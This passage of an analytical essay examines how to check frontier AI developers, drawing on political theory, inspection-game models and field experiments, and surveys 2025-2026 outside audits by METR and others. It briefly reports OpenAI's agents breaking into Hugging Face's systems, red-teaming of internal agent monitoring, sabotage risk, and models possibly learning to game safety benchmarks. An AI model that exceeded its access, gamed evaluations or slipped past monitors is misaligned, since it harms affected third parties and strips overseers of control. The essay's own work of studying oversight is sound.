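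In an example from the criminologist John Braithwaite, appointing twelve jurors instead of one builds in the suspicion that some jurors are corruptible, without accusing any particular juror. Jeremy Bentham relied on publicity, and in *On Publicity* he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" that should not be the system of a regular government. In *Vigilance and Confidence*, Bruno (2017) writes that Bentham recommended a sober distrust of public authorities in general, together with trust in the particular officials and institutions that prove they deserve it. This requires citizens to keep judging both the evidence about officials and the quality of the checks that produce it.

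Applied to AI, Bentham's advice leads to conditional checking, or relying on a developer only while checks show that it behaves safely. Blanket distrust would give a developer little reason to pass the checks, because passing them would not reduce the distrust.

Sztompka adds that institutional distrust builds trust best when authorities hold it in reserve and use it sparingly, after serious breaches. But a check that nobody uses may have stopped working without anyone noticing, so inspections probably need to be routine, even if penalties stay in reserve.

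Checks can also produce more trust than they justify. The legal scholar Johann Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was overseeing it. That trust is misplaced if the human cannot do the job. *The Dark Side of Institutional Trust* points out that institutions have a reason to encourage it anyway, since they face less monitoring when the public trusts them.

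Even an effective check justifies trust only in what it examines. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. If independent agencies had certified that the system met every relevant requirement, a customer would still have reason to distrust it. The insurer profits from overestimating the risk, and better engineering would not remove that conflict of interest.

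### Laux's six principles

Laux condensed Sztompka's twelve principles of democratic government into six for the human oversight of AI. He distrusts the overseers, who may lack skill or have bad incentives. He wrote mainly about public bodies that use AI, in response to the European Union's draft AI Act, but most of the principles could also apply to those who check frontier developers.

- **Justification:** whoever sets up the oversight must give evidence that it works, ideally from experiments.
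- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not soften their findings to win repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which limits the damage one corrupt or biased person can do. Two are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgments.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body accumulates too much power. Several oversight bodies with similar technical ability could check each other.
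- **Justiciability and accountability:** people whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or sue.
- **Transparency:** overseers publish their methods and results, and disclose any AI they use in their own work.

These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors protects their independence but may remove them just as they begin to understand the developer's systems. Madison took the opposite approach with judges, relying on permanent tenure to make them independent. A single long, nonrenewable term might preserve some of the auditors' independence while giving them more time to understand the systems.

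Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more than their competence, which rotation could even reduce. This limit matters for frontier AI because an honest auditor with too little skill could have missed the same signs OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach.

### O'Neill's objection to constant auditing

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that a culture of suspicion can damage the conduct it is supposed to improve, and she compared constant checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of extracts from her BBC Reith Lectures, begins with Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. In the lectures, she criticised the spread of targets and inspections in British public services because officials tend to choose targets that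 are easy to measure, and professionals then put meeting them ahead of their patients or pupils. Documenting their work also leaves professionals less time to do it.

Anthropic's complaint about the perverse incentive in its old safety policy suggests that AI developers could respond in the same way. For example, an auditor who counted completed tests would encourage a developer to run many easy ones.

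One reply is that the possible losses are much larger than in a school inspection. An audit burdensome enough to halve G would still lower the threshold from 99% to about 95% if it cut the expected loss from bad behaviour by nine-tenths. But this reply addresses only the burden of auditing. O'Neill's deeper worry is that auditing makes people behave worse, which would lower P. If an audit left G unchanged and cut the expected loss by nine-tenths, but demoralised staff enough to reduce P from 95% to 90%, P would be just below the new threshold of 91%, and the developer would still not be worth relying on.

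O'Neill wanted to keep accountability but make it what she called intelligent, with independent people who have enough time and expertise judging the substance of the work. Her criticism is strongest against checklists and much weaker against an expert who can examine a developer's systems and question its engineers. AI developers also lack the long-established professional standards that doctors and teachers had before the targets, so auditing has less to damage.

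### Who could check an AI company

The classical checks have rough counterparts for AI companies. Madison's test is whether each counterpart has both the means and a motive to resist the company.

| Classical check | Possible counterpart | Means and motive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second chamber that can refuse consent | Board or safety committee | Can block a release; members may face blame for a disaster | The people it checks may appoint or overrule it |
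| Independent officials with secure posts | Outside auditor | Can inspect records; wants a reputation for accuracy | May depend on the developer for access and future work |
| Executive power | Government regulator | Can stop a release; officials answer to voters | Needs the developer's information, and the state may want the model for itself |
| Independent judges | Courts | Can award damages; victims have a motive to sue | Usually act after the harm, and only if someone can trace it |
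| Publicity | Press | Can damage a company's reputation; gains readers from a scandal | Depends on leaks and disclosures |
| Officeholders' personal ambition | Employees | Know the work and have scarce skills; some want to protect their professional standing | Pay and shares tie them to the company |

Many of the weaknesses come from dependence. Hume noticed that the House of Commons controlled the money and could have taken the Crown's remaining powers one by one. He thought it held back because the Crown had many offices to give away and individual members wanted them. Hume defended this influence, within limits, as necessary to the British constitution. The same mechanism can disable a check in an AI company, for example when an auditor with full legal authority hopes for a job at the developer.

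Coleman offers one way to strengthen an auditor's motive. He distinguishes intermediaries who advise others to trust someone, and risk their credibility, from those who guarantee the result and risk their money. Most auditors are advisers. An insurer that had to pay for a developer's accidents would be a guarantor, although no insurer could cover the largest losses that people fear from AI.

Madison thought the policy of setting rival interests against each other could be found throughout human affairs, "private as well as public". But a private company differs from a branch of government in ways that weaken the comparison. Congress and the president both hold their power under a constitution that gives each of them ways to resist the other. A company's directors usually owe their positions to its shareholders, and the people its models might harm have no part in choosing them. A developer's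 competitors do have rival interests, but competition pushes it to lower its prices and release sooner more reliably than it pushes it to be careful. A developer can also threaten to train its next model in another country, while a branch of government cannot move abroad.

Relying on the state as a check is also dangerous. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then control itself. A state strong enough to stop a model may also be strong enough to take it over. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model shows that governments can want fewer safeguards than a developer does. Madison sought a "double security" by dividing power between the federal government and the states, and then among departments within each. The equivalent for AI would be to give the power to halt a model to a body other than the agencies that want to use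 it, and to let courts review both.

Dividing power in this way is less effective against mistakes. Madison's design sets ambitious people against each other, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Even a rival with a strong motive to expose the company could have helped little in May unless it could read and understand the agents' messages.

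## How much checking makes safe development pay

Coleman's formula treats the probability that a developer behaves well as fixed, but that probability depends partly on checking, because developers respond to how closely people watch them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can show how much checking it takes to make safe development more profitable than unsafe development. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model AI developers and their users.

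*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, so a user trusts a developer to the extent that the user has stopped checking it. An observer can measure this by counting checks, without knowing what the user thinks. The definition is cruder than Hardin's account, though, because someone who never checks for lack of time counts as trusting, whatever they think of the developer.

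### What the developer earns

In the model, a user and a developer interact over several rounds, such as the months of a subscription. The developer supplies either safe or unsafe AI throughout, and the user decides in each round whether to adopt it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | What the developer earns in a round when the user adopts its AI | 4 |
| c | The extra cost of making the AI safe, per round | 0.5 |
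| v | The penalty for supplying unsafe AI, per round of use | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| ε | The monitoring cost, which a user pays for each check | 0 to 2 |
| r | The number of rounds | 10 |

In each round, a user gains 4 from safe AI or loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. The units are arbitrary, and the values are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

Some users always adopt the developer's AI and some never do. The rest practise conditional checking, which means they adopt it at first, check what the developer is doing, and leave if the developer is acting unsafely. The developer's average earnings per round depend on which kind of user it faces.

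| Users | Safe developer | Unsafe developer, v = 0.1 | Unsafe developer, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Check, and leave if unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| Never adopt | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A safe developer with a customer earns b − c per round, where c is the cost of safety, or 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. An unsafe developer earns b − v per round from a user who always adopts, where v is the penalty, or 3.9 when the penalty is 0.1. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, which reduces the developer's average to 0.39 per round. If nobody adopts, a safe developer still loses the 0.5 it spent on safety, while an unsafe one breaks even.

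When the penalty is low, unsafe development is more profitable under both blind trust and blanket distrust, because users who always adopt will buy unsafe AI and those who never adopt won't buy safe AI. Only conditional checking makes safe development more profitable, with a payoff of 3.5 against 0.39 for unsafe development.

Raising the penalty to 1 changes the result for users who always adopt, because the penalty now exceeds the 0.5 the developer saves by neglecting safety. It has no effect for users who never adopt, since the developer incurs the penalty only when somebody uses its AI.

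Real users differ in how they decide, and fairly few of them need to check. If a share s of users check and the rest always adopt, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.9 − 3.51s when the penalty is 0.1. That drops below the 3.5 a safe developer earns once s passes 11.4%, so about one user in nine has to check to protect the rest. Blanket distrust raises the share needed. If half of all users refuse every AI system, the checkers have to be 12.8% of all users, or about a quarter of those still willing to adopt. If more than half of users never adopt, even the penalty of 1 isn't enough by itself to make safe development more profitable.

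### Why users stop checking

Each check also takes ε from the user's payoff, whether the developer is safe or not. Over ten rounds with an unsafe developer, a user who always adopts loses an average of 0.8 per round. A user who checks every round is harmed only once, so they lose an average of 0.08 per round plus ε. Constant checking is therefore better than always adopting only if the share of unsafe developers is greater than ε/0.72. That threshold is 14% when ε is 0.1 and 69% when ε is 0.5. When ε is 1, the user loses more by checking every round than the checks prevent, even if every developer is unsafe.

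Users can save money by checking less often once a developer has a record of acting safely. One strategy in the model is to check every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, this takes an average of 4.75 checks in ten rounds instead of ten. Another strategy is to drop to the same rate after three unsafe rounds, checking only to see whether the developer has improved.

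Bashir and colleagues simulated users and developers who gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. They began with equal numbers following each strategy and set the penalty at 0.1. When checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly, almost all developers became safe. At ε = 0.5, behavior cycled. Users stopped checking once most developers were safe, developers then became unsafe, and users resumed checking after the resulting damage. At ε = 1, users soon stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned AI.

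Successful checking discourages further checking here because everyone benefits when a check disciplines the developer, but only the person who checks does the work. This is a good argument for institutional distrust, because a public audit lets one body do most of the checking and users then need only read the result. Bashir and colleagues recommend audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations because all of them lower ε.

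The cost at which safety collapses depends heavily on how people learn. In a second set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. Safety was fairly robust at ε = 1, began to fail at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. Occasional random choices kept a few checkers in the population, which was enough to make unsafe development unprofitable. When 10% of choices were random instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at ε = 2. With faster learning and less experimentation, safety had already collapsed at ε = 1. The finding that higher costs reduce safety is more believable than any particular threshold.

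### Three situations that last

Bashir and colleagues also worked out which situations persist once a population has reached them.

- **Nobody adopts AI, and developers make it unsafe.** This persists whenever unsafe AI harms its users.
- **Everybody adopts unsafe AI.** This persists if unsafe AI still does its users some good and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.
- **Everybody adopts safe AI.** This persists if the penalty is higher than the cost of safety.

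Even when the penalty is high, everyone may refuse to adopt AI. Developers have no reason to pay for safety if nobody will adopt their AI, and nobody has a reason to adopt AI if all of it is unsafe. Blanket distrust can therefore be self-fulfilling, even under rules that would keep AI safe if people trusted developers more.

The analysis also casts some doubt on the good result in the simulation where checking lowers users' payoffs only slightly. When the penalty is only 0.1, no fully safe situation is stable if checking lowers those payoffs at all, because users can always gain a little by giving it up. The safety in that simulation may therefore be temporary.

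Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor user vigilance is sufficient alone. In their model, however, regulation can be enough once everybody adopts, because a penalty above 0.5 then keeps development safe even if no user ever checks. This result assumes that the penalty reaches every unsafe developer whose AI somebody uses, but in reality someone has to catch them. If inspectors catch only one unsafe developer in ten, an average penalty of 1 requires a fine of 10, and the result depends on whether the inspectors keep looking.

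### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. Here a developer decides whether to violate a safety rule, and an inspector decides whether to check, without either knowing the other's choice. The developer gains g from a violation but pays a fine f, larger than g, if caught. A check costs the inspector k, and catching a violation earns the inspector a reward w, larger than k. The reward could be money, promotion or public credit.

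| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer g − f, inspector w − k | Developer g, inspector 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, inspector −k | Developer 0, inspector 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the developer complies and the checks waste money, but if the inspector never checks, the developer breaks the rules and checking becomes worthwhile. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the calculation in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

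Let x be the probability that the developer violates. Checking earns the inspector xw − k on average, and not checking earns nothing. The inspector is indifferent when xw − k = 0, so:

x = k / w

Let y be the probability that the inspector checks. Violating earns the developer g − yf on average, and complying earns nothing. The developer is indifferent when g − yf = 0, so:

y = g / f

The fine appears only in the formula for how often the inspector checks. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives an example in which g is 5, k is 5 and w is 10. The inspector checks 83% of the time (5/6) when the fine is 6, and 20% of the time (5/25) when it is 25. The violation rate is 50% (5/10) in both cases.

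The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known and stated it in the title of *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). A larger fine makes violations less attractive at first, so inspectors find fewer of them and cut back their checks. With fewer checks, violations become attractive again and rise until checking is worth the inspectors' trouble. In an earlier article, *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis contrasted a driver who might meet a police patrol with someone deciding whether to go out in the rain without an umbrella, since the police, unlike the weather, respond to what people do.

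According to the formula, lawmakers who want fewer violations should change the inspector's costs and rewards. Halving the cost of a check to 2.5 would reduce violations from 50% to 25%, and so would doubling the reward to 20. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the inspector is also penalised for investigating someone who has done nothing wrong. If that penalty were 5 in Rauhut and Junker's example, the violation rate would rise from 50% to 67%. A regulator that gets more criticism for investigating an innocent company than for missing a guilty one may be in this position.

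Agarwal and colleagues tried to improve the training of AI models by having one model answer questions and another audit the answers. Because stronger penalties also weakened the incentive to audit, they kept adjusting both models' rewards as their behaviour changed. This reduced false answers on programming tests by as much as 52% compared with the best alternative method they tested. A legislature cannot revise its penalties nearly as often as a training program can.

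### When larger fines do work

Real people only partly follow the inspection game's prediction about fines. Rauhut and Junker tested it with 196 participants, some of whom could steal money from each other while others could pay to inspect them. Each participant made 15 decisions under a low fine and 15 under a high one, in an order that differed between two versions of the experiment. Raising the fine reduced inspections, but by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced thefts, which the theory predicts should have stayed at 50%. Rauhut and Junker think fines deter people because people are less calculating than the theory assumes. Rauhut (2009) found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in this kind of game.

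Frontier developers employ lawyers and can study a regulator for years, so they may behave more like the calculating players the theory assumes than students in a laboratory do. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about companies than about individuals.

Ishikawa and Fontanari offer a different reason to expect fines to work. In a limited population whose members imitate each other, violations can die out by chance, and a high fine makes this more likely. A fine only slightly larger than the gain from a violation also worked well in their simulations, while fines in between did worst. They also found that the size of the fine made no difference when inspectors were extremely rare. These results depend on a strategy dying out by chance among many imitators, so they are a doubtful guide to an industry with a handful of leading companies.

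The prediction also changes if the inspector has a stake in the outcome. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a game in which the inspector keeps the fine and suffers a loss, equal to the violator's gain, from every violation that escapes. They also allow checks to fail. If λ is the probability that a check catches a violation, the violation rate becomes:

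x = k / (λ(g + f))

With k and g still at 5 and λ at 0.8, raising the fine from 6 to 25 cuts violations from 57% to 21%. If λ then fell to 0.4, violations would double to 42%. A fine therefore reduces violations when the inspector gains from collecting it. A regulator may also have other incentives, which more elaborate models include. The experiment in *Encouraging compliance* (2014) supports using fines rather than rewards, because fines deterred violations while bonuses for compliance had a much weaker effect than the theory predicted.

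Committing to a schedule of checks is probably the most useful remedy for AI. In the basic game, the inspector decides each time whether a check is worth making. Suppose a law instead required random checks 21% of the time, with a fine of 25. A violation would then earn the developer 5 − (0.21 × 25), an average loss of 0.25, so the developer would comply. The checking rate would rise only from 20% to 21%, but violations would fall from 50% to zero. With a fine of 6, the law would have to require checks at least 84% of the time for the same result. Under a binding schedule, a larger fine therefore reduces the number of checks needed without increasing violations.

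The schedule must bind the inspector even when every check finds nothing, because an inspector who was free to choose would stop checking. This is a reason to build distrust into rules instead of leaving it to officials' suspicions, and a further reason to make inspections routine. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, when the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the law as long as some visits remain. A regulator that had visibly used up its visits for the year would lose this protection until the next year.

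### Checking by record

Inspectors can also make conditional checking a formal policy by watching companies with bad records more closely. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* credits this approach to a 1988 model by Harrington. Companies then have a second reason to comply, because getting caught brings closer scrutiny in future as well as a fine.

Suppose a violation is worth 5 to a company, the fine is 6 and inspectors catch half of all violations. The average fine per violation is 3, so the violation pays. If getting caught also led to extra inspections that cost the company another 6, the average cost would be 6 and the violation would no longer pay. The threat of extra inspections works only if companies with good records get lighter treatment. Under blanket distrust, every company is already under the strictest regime, so getting caught can't lead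 to more inspections.

The best evidence comes from air pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives repeat offenders higher fines and designates the worst of them as high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how industrial plants respond to this policy and estimates what would happen if the agency ignored their records. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage constant. These are model estimates, because the agency did not abandon the policy, but they concern pollution itself and not just the adoption of a rule.

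In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups depending on whether inspections had found them complying. The groups had different chances of inspection and different fines. Participants' behaviour changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts.

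Lighter checks for a good record make most sense when the record is informative. Passing many emissions tests is evidence about a plant's emissions, but avoiding catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence about a developer's risk of causing one. For a developer with a good record, a regulator could reasonably relax its checks on common faults while keeping its checks on the most dangerous abilities just as strict.

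### What the models leave out

Users in *Trust or Check?* leave unsafe developers because unsafe AI harms them, but they may have no reason to leave when the harm falls on bystanders. In some simulations by Bashir and colleagues, unsafe AI still gave users a small benefit, and users generally kept adopting it. Only a strong penalty then kept developers building AI safely. Checking by users therefore probably does very little to protect bystanders.

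Business customers may not give developers enough reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with their customers. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from making its model safer only through the fees they pay. It may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the value it creates. Tsoy reaches this result by considering only the interests of the companies and their customers, without including catastrophic risks.

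A catastrophe would also remove the later rounds that conditional checking relies on. If r is 1, an unsafe developer facing users who check earns (4 − 0.1)/1 = 3.9, more than the 3.5 it would earn by being safe. The users discover the problem and leave, but only after the developer has made its money and the harm has occurred. For this kind of risk, checks have to come before any use, internal or public.

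Another generous assumption is that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe. Suppose instead that each check detects unsafe AI only some of the time, and that users keep adopting it until a check succeeds. At a 10% detection rate, 29% of users would have to check for safe development to pay better than unsafe development, compared with 11% when detection is certain. At a 5% rate, 52% would have to check. Below about 2.4%, unsafe development would pay better even if every user checked in every round.

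Professional auditors face the same difficulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control examined. The chance of catching a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³, or 69%, over three. The 69% figure assumes that the audits are independent. If the auditor's method cannot detect a kind of fault, repeating the audit every year will not help. In that case, better detection methods are worth more than additional audits or larger fines.

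In all these models, the developer chooses between safe and unsafe conduct, but sometimes the developer does not know about the fault either, as in the Hugging Face breach. A penalty cannot deter a company from something it does not know it is doing, though it can encourage the company to look harder for such problems.

The models also don't account for how few frontier developers there are. Bashir and colleagues simulate either 100 developers or an unlimited number, and none can escape a penalty by moving elsewhere. With only a handful of developers, a user who leaves one may find the others no safer, and a government may hesitate to punish a company it depends on. But a small industry is also easier to inspect. Much of the theory of inspection deals with how to spread too few inspectors over too many sites, whereas a regulator with enough skilled staff could examine every frontier developer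 before every major release.

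## What outside audits find, and who chooses the auditor

Much of the close inspection of frontier developers in 2025 and 2026 came from small outside groups that the developers had let in. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Because a developer can usually decline to invite an auditor back, the auditor's incentives need as much scrutiny as the developer's.

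### Testing a model and auditing a company

Outside testers often examine a model before its release. METR's *Updates* lists such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An audit of the company checks whether its safeguards work, whether staff follow the safety policy, and whether public claims match the internal evidence.

The Hugging Face breach shows why the difference matters. METR published its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test on June 26, and by July 11 OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Even a perfect test of the model could not have shown that OpenAI had missed warning signs in May. An auditor has to read internal messages and talk to staff to learn that.

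How much an auditor finds depends on access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days after the breach.

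A later assessment at Anthropic went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that builds better AI could advance too quickly for people to supervise it.

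This access showed that Anthropic expressed more doubt in its private risk report than in its public one, which no test of a model would have revealed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described its research as faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

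### Payment, publication and consequences

METR is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, but it does accept extensive free use of the companies' models. Other evaluators take payment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* says that in many cases AI companies have bought testing services from the groups that review them and have lured away those groups' staff with better offers.

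The public often sees only a summary of an outside audit. After a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, METR (2026) gave the full 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff. Withholding the details is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how many findings a developer ignored.

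Finding a fault has no automatic consequence either. The developer decides whether to fix it, and an auditor who disagrees can leave or, if the agreement allows it, publish the finding.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence for distrusting the auditor as well as the firm comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

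The rules for auditors were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that disclosed a fee paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of a proper audit at most plants, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

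All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, and the researchers randomly selected half for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the scheme assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a "back-check".
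- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Near the end, the agency also back-checked some of the plants still under the old system and found that 29% of readings from ordinary audits falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

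A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that the plants' average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. Few studies of auditing measure a safety outcome like this. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

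Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had not hired them. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on the arrangement, and the audits could be improved without replacing them. The result also suggests that the rotation Laux recommends does little by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but a plant that chose its auditor could also choose the successor.

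Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries.

### Applying the experiment to AI

One obstacle is that pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. A second team can sample the same chimney and compare the numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' safety benchmarks. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about such a risk. Back-checks would work better on narrower facts, such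 as whether a monitoring system was running on a given day or whether a test finished before staff began using a model.

The other obstacle is the small number of audits. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one is checked. At the same rate, an auditor who files only three reports a year on AI developers and falsifies all three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). To restore the 89%, the agency would have to repeat a little over half of the audits, which would still not be much work in total because there are so few developers.

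### What developers changed after an audit

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI later extended its monitoring.

It is unclear how much of that extension OpenAI owed to the audit. The two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, began their three weeks of work on July 21, the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. They examined the system as it stood up to that date, while OpenAI was already changing it. The breach gave the company a strong reason to improve its monitoring whatever the auditors found. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the year's incidents, so accidents alone were clearly influencing developers. The audit probably helped OpenAI decide what to fix and may have made it act sooner.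 Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the faults, but that the auditors have not verified this.

The earlier exercise at Anthropic gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, though the safety gain was modest. The METR employee discovered several new weaknesses, and some had been fixed by the time METR described the work in March 2026. METR did not think any of them seriously undermined Anthropic's main claims about the risk of sabotage.

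An outside review can also improve a developer's tests. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments for assessing the dangers of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Better experiments matter a great deal for such a model because the developer cannot recall it after release, but they reduce risk only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result.

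Other evaluations came too late to affect the decision they concerned. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold on November 5, almost four months after the July date it was assessing. By then, METR could make its disagreement public but not get Anthropic to treat those models more cautiously over the summer. The outside testing that OpenAI finished after broad internal use also came too late.

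### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could reduce this delay. With the employee-like access that Amodei offered in September 2026, they can watch a model during training and hear about decisions before anyone carries them out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

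METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It opened with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since such information could speed up a race that METR considers dangerous. But readers can't examine the redacted evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment, which makes METR's independence more important.

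On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. For example, METR's first assessment of model behaviour covers one large training run. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, because its main audience is the company's own researchers.

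Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule on employee conversations protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it could also hold back the most useful kind of evidence, such as an employee's account of a warning that managers missed and no document recorded.

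### The dispute over independence

Critics think METR is too close to the companies it examines. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

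Journalists have reported similar objections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Neither reply removes the personal connection.

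*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that sceptics in the industry think METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors as an auditor. Even an auditor that is strict with every company could be unsuitable if one of them suspected it of favouring another.

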